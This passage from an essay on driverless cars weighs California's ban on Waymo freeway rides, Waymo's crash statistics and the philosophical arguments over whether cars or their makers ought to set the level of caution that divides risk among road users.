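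The order also has drawbacks. Freeways have no crossings and few pedestrians, and they generally have fewer deaths per mile than city streets. Trips rerouted through town take longer and pass more people on foot. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) points out that losing freeways could change Waymo's routes, ride lengths and prices compared with Uber's. The DMV protected road workers by accepting slower journeys and probably some extra risk to pedestrians. That was a reasonable choice given the repeated failures, but the department has not published an estimate of the delays or the added risk.

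On 19 November Waymo filed two federal recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times reports that the company is still working on the remedy. The other followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer, but then something briefly blocked its view of him. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November.

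CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, to return to the freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The department will then review that evidence. The public statements don't specify how reliable the cars must be.

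How much evidence Waymo needs depends heavily on the figure chosen. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about two a week. If the fault were unchanged and the cars drove as much as before, they would have only about a 2% chance of going two weeks without an incident, so doing so would be good evidence of some improvement. To show with 95% confidence that incidents had become a hundred times rarer, the same fleet would have to drive for about three years without one. Waymo can't collect evidence at that rate during the ban, because it may test on California's freeways only with a person behind the wheel. The DMV will therefore have to decide how much uncertainty about the danger to road workers it can accept before it lets the cars back.

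## Arguments for and against leaving these decisions to the car

California's DMV can decide how safe Waymo's cars must be around road workers, but the car has to decide when to brake for a particular row of cones. Leaving a decision to the car or its programmers can therefore mean letting them set the level of caution, or only having them apply a level that someone else has set.

Suppose a regulator has ruled that hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, so a car should brake once the chance of a collision reaches about 0.1%. A driverless car detects a woman at the kerb, estimates the chance of hitting her at 0.3% and brakes, applying the regulator's level of caution. If the maker had chosen the figure of 1,000, the car would be applying the maker's level instead. If the figure had emerged from training without anybody choosing it, the car would have set the level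 itself, in the only sense that present-day cars can.

The same distinction applies when people delegate to other people. A babysitter who has promised to keep a child away from the road applies the parents' level of caution when she decides that the front garden is too close, but sets her own if she decides the parents worry too much. Applying a level of caution still takes judgement, and the argument from inductive risk implies that value judgements are also involved when software classifies what it detects. But people can trust a babysitter, or a car, with applying a level of caution and not with setting one.

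### Can a car act for moral reasons?

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that a machine cannot act for moral reasons. Applied to driving, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who decides to put another person's life at risk should do so for the right moral reasons.
2. Acting for a moral reason takes beliefs or attitudes that a machine does not have.
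3. So a machine should not decide to put people's lives at risk.

They support the first premise with the example of a soldier who feels no moral concern for anyone. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to war even if he never broke the rules. They also doubt that any set of rules can capture moral judgement. If they are right, a machine that follows rules would eventually go wrong. A car that learns to drive partly avoids this problem, because nobody has to write the rules down.

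The first premise is harder to accept for driving than for war. A pedestrian wants the car to stop for her, and it's hard to see how the car wrongs her if it stops because a number crossed a threshold. Purves and his colleagues also accept that other considerations can outweigh their objection, for instance if machines made far fewer mistakes than people.

Some people expect driverless cars to make fewer factual and practical mistakes, such as misjudging a distance or braking late, but don't expect them to have better moral judgement. The Cruise car that dragged a woman along the street had made a factual mistake about where it hit her. The Waymo cars that drove away from stopped school buses to clear the road had the wrong priority, which better sensors would not have corrected.

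van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, challenge the case for building machines that reason morally for themselves. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt somebody, so its handlers train it to be safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, an AI system called Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and reports them to the operator, who makes the decision. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think that what most dangerous machines need is safety engineering, like the sensor that keeps a lift door from closing on people. If a machine is too complex to predict, its owners can restrict where they use it.

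A driverless car is a harder case than either example. Corti has an operator, but nobody is there to decide for the car in the half-second before it brakes. The car also protects pedestrians by delaying other people, whereas a lift door can protect everybody with almost no downside. Engineers told only to make the car safe wouldn't know how much delay to accept.

Even so, the distinction holds if people settle that question beforehand, because the car is then in a morally charged situation but doesn't decide what matters. Byford, Fossa and colleagues (2019), who defend machine ethics against van Wynsberghe and Robbins, distinguish machines designed to avoid unethical consequences from machines designed to behave ethically. A car that applies a level of caution set by people only needs to be the first kind. The objection that machines have no moral reasons is therefore weak against letting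 a car apply that level, but much stronger against letting the car set it.

### Is there anyone to blame?

Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Robert Sparrow used the idea against autonomous weapons in 2007. For cars, the argument is:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they could control or foresee what caused it.
2. The makers of a learning system cannot fully foresee what it will do, and its passengers do not control it.
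3. It makes no sense to blame the machine, which cannot understand blame or suffer punishment.
4. So when the machine harms someone, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to send autonomous weapons to war. A similar conclusion about driverless cars would keep them off any street where they might kill someone.

Nyholm replies that a driverless car acts together with the people who give it its goals, monitor its performance, and can update it or take it off the road. He compares this to a collaboration in which humans are the senior partners, and places responsibility mainly with whoever is in charge. For a fleet of driverless taxis, the company is clearly in charge.

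In 2015, Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin considered whether the user of a driverless car should be responsible for the harm it causes. They argued against requiring users to watch the road and intervene, because people can't do this reliably and a car that needed constant watching would lose most of its value. They also worried that holding makers fully liable might discourage them from selling cars that would save lives. They suggested instead that all users share responsibility and pay for the harm through a tax or compulsory insurance, since everyone who uses a driverless car imposes a small risk on others and it is mostly luck whose car hits somebody.

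An insurance fund is a good answer to the question of who pays, but it doesn't help much with blame. The parents of a child killed by a car may want someone to explain the decision and answer for it, and a fund can't do that.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* questions the third premise. It argues that military robots should be able to interpret and respond to people's blame, because they will sometimes make mistakes. Engineers can already retrain a car after a crash, which may prevent another, but the victim's family still has nobody who can sincerely apologise.

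The second premise is too strong for most of the crashes and violations described so far. Uber knew that people crossed in the middle of the road and still released software that did not account for it. Waymo knew about the school buses after the first complaints. The owner of an aggressive dog can be responsible for a bite without knowing which child the dog would bite, and an engineer can likewise be responsible for a collision without foreseeing that exact collision.

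The gap is wider when a car does something harmful that it learned in training and that no reasonable test would have revealed. It is widest if the car set its own level of caution, because nobody chose the priority that led to the harm. If a person or a public body set the level, they can be questioned about it, even if the car applied it in a situation they had never imagined.

### Who may divide risk among strangers?

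Himmelreich's view that these disagreements need a political answer leads to an objection about authority:

1. A level of caution divides risk and delay among people who disagree about how to divide them.
2. Nobody may impose such a division on people who reject it, unless those people have agreed to be bound or have a say in the rules.
3. Pedestrians have not agreed to be bound by a company's settings and have no say in them.
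4. So a company may not set the level of caution alone.

This argument applies even if the company chooses well. An engineer might pick the same speed that a public inquiry would have picked and still lack the authority to impose it. Smith, the legal scholar, made the related point in Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015) that there isn't always a single right choice in designing these cars, and that engineers shouldn't presume to know it.

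Companies could reply that businesses impose risks on strangers all the time. A delivery firm that sets a tight schedule makes hundreds of drivers hurry past schools, without a public vote. That is true, but the law limits how fast the drivers may go and how long they may work, and voters can change those limits. The second premise is most plausible if it requires limits of this kind and lets the firm choose within them, rather than requiring a vote on every software setting.

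The existing comparisons with careful human drivers set few such limits. Suryana and colleagues point out that the UN's reference models cover dangers such as a vehicle cutting in sharply, where everyone benefits if the car responds well. They call these cases ethically straightforward. The models don't specify how much time a passenger should lose to make a pedestrian safer.

Public authority doesn't guarantee a fair result, so people also need some protection that a majority can't remove, including protection against companies.

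The objection about authority is a reason not to let the car set its own level of caution, but it hardly counts against letting the car follow a level already set, because nobody wants a legislature to decide whether a car should brake for the woman at the kerb.

### One mistake in every car

Because every car in a fleet runs the same software, a single wrong priority can cause the same mistake thousands of times. Human drivers also have bad priorities, but these vary from driver to driver.

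Repeating a fault across a whole fleet does not necessarily cause more harm on average. If one in every 100 human drivers always passes parked vans too fast, and a fleet's software has a one-in-100 chance of containing the same fault, the expected number of dangerous passes is equal. But in the fleet, either every car makes them or none does. Whether that is worse depends on how quickly people notice the fault and how well they can repair it.

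Fleets have an advantage because no city could change thousands of drivers' habits as quickly as Waymo updated how its cars respond to school buses. But the school bus violations continued after the update. A fault that never causes a recorded crash could also last for years, such as one that makes timid pedestrians wait longer than bold ones.

This objection counts against careless releases whether the fault is in setting a level of caution or in applying it. A maker can reduce the danger by releasing new software to a few cars first, which catches common problems such as needless braking. If a fault appears only in rare situations, such as when a hidden child runs into the road, a few cars may not drive far enough to reveal it before the whole fleet has the software.

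### Refusing to choose is also a choice

Slowing down to pass a parked van lowers the risk of hitting a child hidden behind it but adds delay, so any speed is a trade-off between the two. A city that bans driverless cars leaves that trade-off to human drivers, many of whom have never thought about it.

This argument is a good answer to people who object to software having priorities at all, but it doesn't show whose priorities the software should have. Opponents can also point out that human drivers face prosecution individually and live with what they have done, which gives each of them a reason to take care. So the argument helps to justify letting cars apply a level of caution, but it doesn't justify letting a company set that level.

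Supporters of leaving these decisions to the car add that people can examine priorities set in advance. A driver who hits a child has a second or two to react, and may not know afterwards why she was going at that speed. Engineers can run software through the same street a thousand times, change one detail and compare the results, which nobody can do with a person.

Planning these decisions in advance is only a potential advantage if the company keeps its settings and results secret. Some people may also find a risk that someone accepted deliberately, in advance, worse than one a driver took without thinking. But road authorities accept risks in this way when they set speed limits, and most people would prefer them to consider the consequences first. If advance planning makes the choice more deliberate, that is a reason to let others examine and criticise it.

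### Do driverless cars injure fewer people?

The most important argument for driverless cars is that they may injure fewer people. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of American state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept human drivers' record.

The evidence comes almost entirely from Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage data. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the independent study behind the IIHS summary cited earlier, is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. A peer-reviewed 2025 paper on Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles gives separate results for pedestrians, which Waymo summarises. The company's safety page extends the comparison to June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of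 Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports another study based on insurance claims.

| Study | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Reduction per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper on Waymo, 2025 | 56.7 million | human drivers in the same areas | 92% in crashes that injure pedestrians, 82% for cyclists, 82% for motorcyclists |
| Teoh and colleagues | about 50 million, to December 2024 | all human drivers in the same urban areas, without freeways | 68% in crashes worth reporting to the police |
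| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | all insured drivers, and drivers of the newest cars | 92% and 90% in injury claims |
| Waymo's safety page | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | human drivers in the same cities, weighted by where Waymo drives | 82% in injury crashes, 93% in those that injure pedestrians, 95% in serious ones |

#### How the independent study worked

Companies must report far more minor crashes to NHTSA than human drivers report to the police. To make the two comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. Of 736 crashes on public roads, 22% met or might have met this standard. According to IIHS, 64 of these involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

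Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and a human driver at the overall rate would have had about two crashes in that distance.

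The researchers are independent of Waymo, but they rely on its mileage data and crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gives reason to treat such descriptions with care. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from the companies' descriptions alone. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other party, but the model classified only seven of them that way. The descriptions also often omitted police involvement.

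Teoh and colleagues may therefore have missed some Waymo crashes, but they would have to have missed about 140, more than twice the number they found, to remove the whole difference.

Jang's own comparison looks at the mix of crash types, so it doesn't require mileage data. Collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, and so do crashes involving only one vehicle. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was hit about eight times for every time it hit another vehicle. These results are consistent with the cars being good at avoiding collisions they would cause, but they don't show how often the cars crash.

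#### Empty cars

Just over half of the driverless crashes Jang studied involved a car with no passengers. Among the more serious crashes, somebody was hurt in 14% of those with an empty driverless car, 44% of those with an occupied one and 66% of those with a human driver. An empty car has fewer people to injure, however well it drives, and Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

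Empty driving also makes crash rates per mile look better than rates per trip. If a taxi drives two miles for each mile it carries a passenger, a 93% reduction per mile becomes 86% per passenger mile, and the reduction for all injury crashes falls from 82% to 64%. Both would still be very large improvements.

#### Pedestrians

Waymo reports that its cars were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians over 271.3 million miles, and estimates that human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance. Because seven is a small number, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 84% to 97% when accounting for chance alone.

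Waymo raises the human figure because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. The finding doesn't depend on this correction, since without it human drivers would have had about 63 such crashes and the reduction would be 89%.

Waymo's crash total includes only collisions that involve contact with its car, so it would omit a woman who falls while jumping out of the way. It also omits people who give up trying to cross. The total combines children and adults, so it can't show whether small children benefit as much as everyone else.

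#### Deaths

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and by its count its cars were in about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. That is strong evidence about the combined category, but most of the cases in it are injuries.

Teoh and colleagues found no reported fatal crash involving any company's automated cars between July 2021 and December 2024. This is only limited reassurance, because the US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so an average human driver would probably also cover Waymo's 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

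Even over 271.3 million miles, only about three deaths would be expected at the national rate. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death. About one in six Americans killed on the roads is a pedestrian, so roughly half a pedestrian death would be expected over the same distance, or somewhat more on city streets. It is reasonable to infer that cars that cause far fewer serious injuries will also cause fewer deaths, but nobody can yet measure a difference in pedestrian deaths directly.

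#### The drivers in the comparison

All these studies compare Waymo with ordinary drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it would like to use attentive, sober drivers as a benchmark, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. The insurance study comes closest to a stricter test by separating out drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, and its results hardly change.

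The comparisons also leave out freeways, where California has since banned Waymo's driverless cars, and include almost no snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts warn the cars drive only on urban roads they have already mapped. None of the results can be applied to another company's software.

Within those limits, the case for letting the cars decide is strong. Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile on city streets than the drivers they might replace, and banning them would probably lead to more injuries. Smith asked in 2015 how to balance caution against urgency when delay also leads to deaths, and these figures make the harm from delay much easier to see. They support letting these cars keep roughly their present level of caution, but they don't show that Waymo should set it, since the same cars would be as safe if a regulator had approved the same settings.

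### Does a better average justify the way risk is divided?

In a hypothetical town, human drivers injure 100 people a year, and the town can replace them with either of two driverless fleets.

| People injured each year | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In cars | 60 | 5 | 21 |
| Adults on foot | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Children on foot | 10 | 15 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 35 |

Fleet A injures fewer people overall, but it injures five more children a year than human drivers do. Those children's parents could fairly complain that the town had made the streets safer for people in cars at their children's expense. Fleet B injures five more people in total than Fleet A, but it leaves every group much safer than human drivers did.

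Someone who cares only about the total number of injuries will choose Fleet A, and can point out that the extra people injured by Fleet B have families too. I think the town should choose Fleet B because its passengers would still be far safer than they are now, whereas Fleet A would increase the danger to children, who gain the least from the cars and can't vote.

A strict rule against making any group worse off would go too far, however. It would rule out a fleet that cut total injuries from 100 to 10 but raised injuries in a small group from two to three. A better policy would require a search for a setting that avoids any such increase, and a very good reason for accepting one.

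Waymo's figures show steep falls in injury crashes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so they don't resemble Fleet A's, at least for large groups. A regulator would need separate figures for children, older people and different neighbourhoods to rule out a similar problem in smaller groups.

Even a fleet that makes everybody safer may impose risks it could easily avoid, for example by passing a school queue slightly too fast. Comparing driverless cars with human drivers shows whether a town is better off having the cars. To judge a setting, such as the cars' speed near a school, the town also has to compare it with other settings the same cars could use.

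### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control came out of the debate over autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it in 2018 into two conditions, which other researchers have since applied to cars:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and changes its behaviour when those reasons change.
- **Tracing:** someone involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and how it affects people, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

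Neither condition requires a person at the wheel, and involving a person isn't enough to meet them. In Austin, a car passed a school bus because a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. A human had made the last decision, but the car no longer responded to the reason for staying stopped.

Suryana and colleagues define the relevant reasons as considerations that justify an action, as distinct from whatever motivates people. A passenger's impatience may explain why she wants the car to hurry without justifying it. The definition helps, but tracking these reasons is not enough. Safety, punctuality and the law can all be relevant to the same decision, and a car could respond to all of them while weighing them in a way nobody had authorised. Meaningful human control therefore needs to be accompanied by an answer to who has the authority to decide how the car weighs these reasons.

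#### A car that learned its caution

A driverless car might learn to pass parked vans from a million recordings of human drivers. It might then slow from 25 mph to 21 for the 50 metres beside a row of vans, even though nobody chose that speed or wrote it down.

Engineers can test whether a car responds to the reasons for slowing by replaying a scene and changing one part at a time, a method that can also reveal racial bias. The car should slow more if a ball rolls into the road or children are playing on the pavement. Good results would still leave some doubt, because the network may have learned to respond to something that usually appears alongside those reasons. If most recordings near schools included a crossing guard in a bright jacket, the car might slow for the jacket and pass the school at full speed when the guard was away.

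A car that learns by imitating recorded drivers also copies motives that don't justify their driving, such as haste. So the car might meet the tracking condition in many scenes and fail it in others, and only testing would show where it fails.

The car clearly fails the tracing condition. The engineers understand how they trained the network, but nobody knew that the car would pass vans at 21 mph or accepted the risk of that speed. The car would fail the condition even if 21 mph turned out to be a sensible speed.

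The maker could fix much of this by measuring the car's behaviour and working out what it implies. Slowing further, from 21 mph to 17, would add about 1.25 seconds over the 50 metres. That time is worth just under half a cent by the official American values used earlier. Suppose the engineers estimate that slowing down would also lower the chance of a death by one in 500 million. By staying at 21 mph, the car behaves as if preventing a death were worth less than about $2.3 million, a quarter of the official figure. Nobody put that value into the software, and many people would reject it if they saw it.

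Once someone has calculated the value, a named person at the company can be asked to defend it, and a regulator can reject it or require a slower speed. If they approve the speed, people have adopted the car's level of caution, even though the car first learned it by imitation. Until then, allowing the car on the road would let its training set that level.

The approval covers only what the engineers tested. In a snowstorm or a street market, the network may behave as though it placed a quite different value on a life, one that nobody had agreed to. A regulator could follow van Wynsberghe and Robbins's advice and restrict the car to conditions resembling the tests. The regulator would also have to require new tests after each round of training, because training on new recordings of motorway driving could change how fast the car passes a van outside a school.
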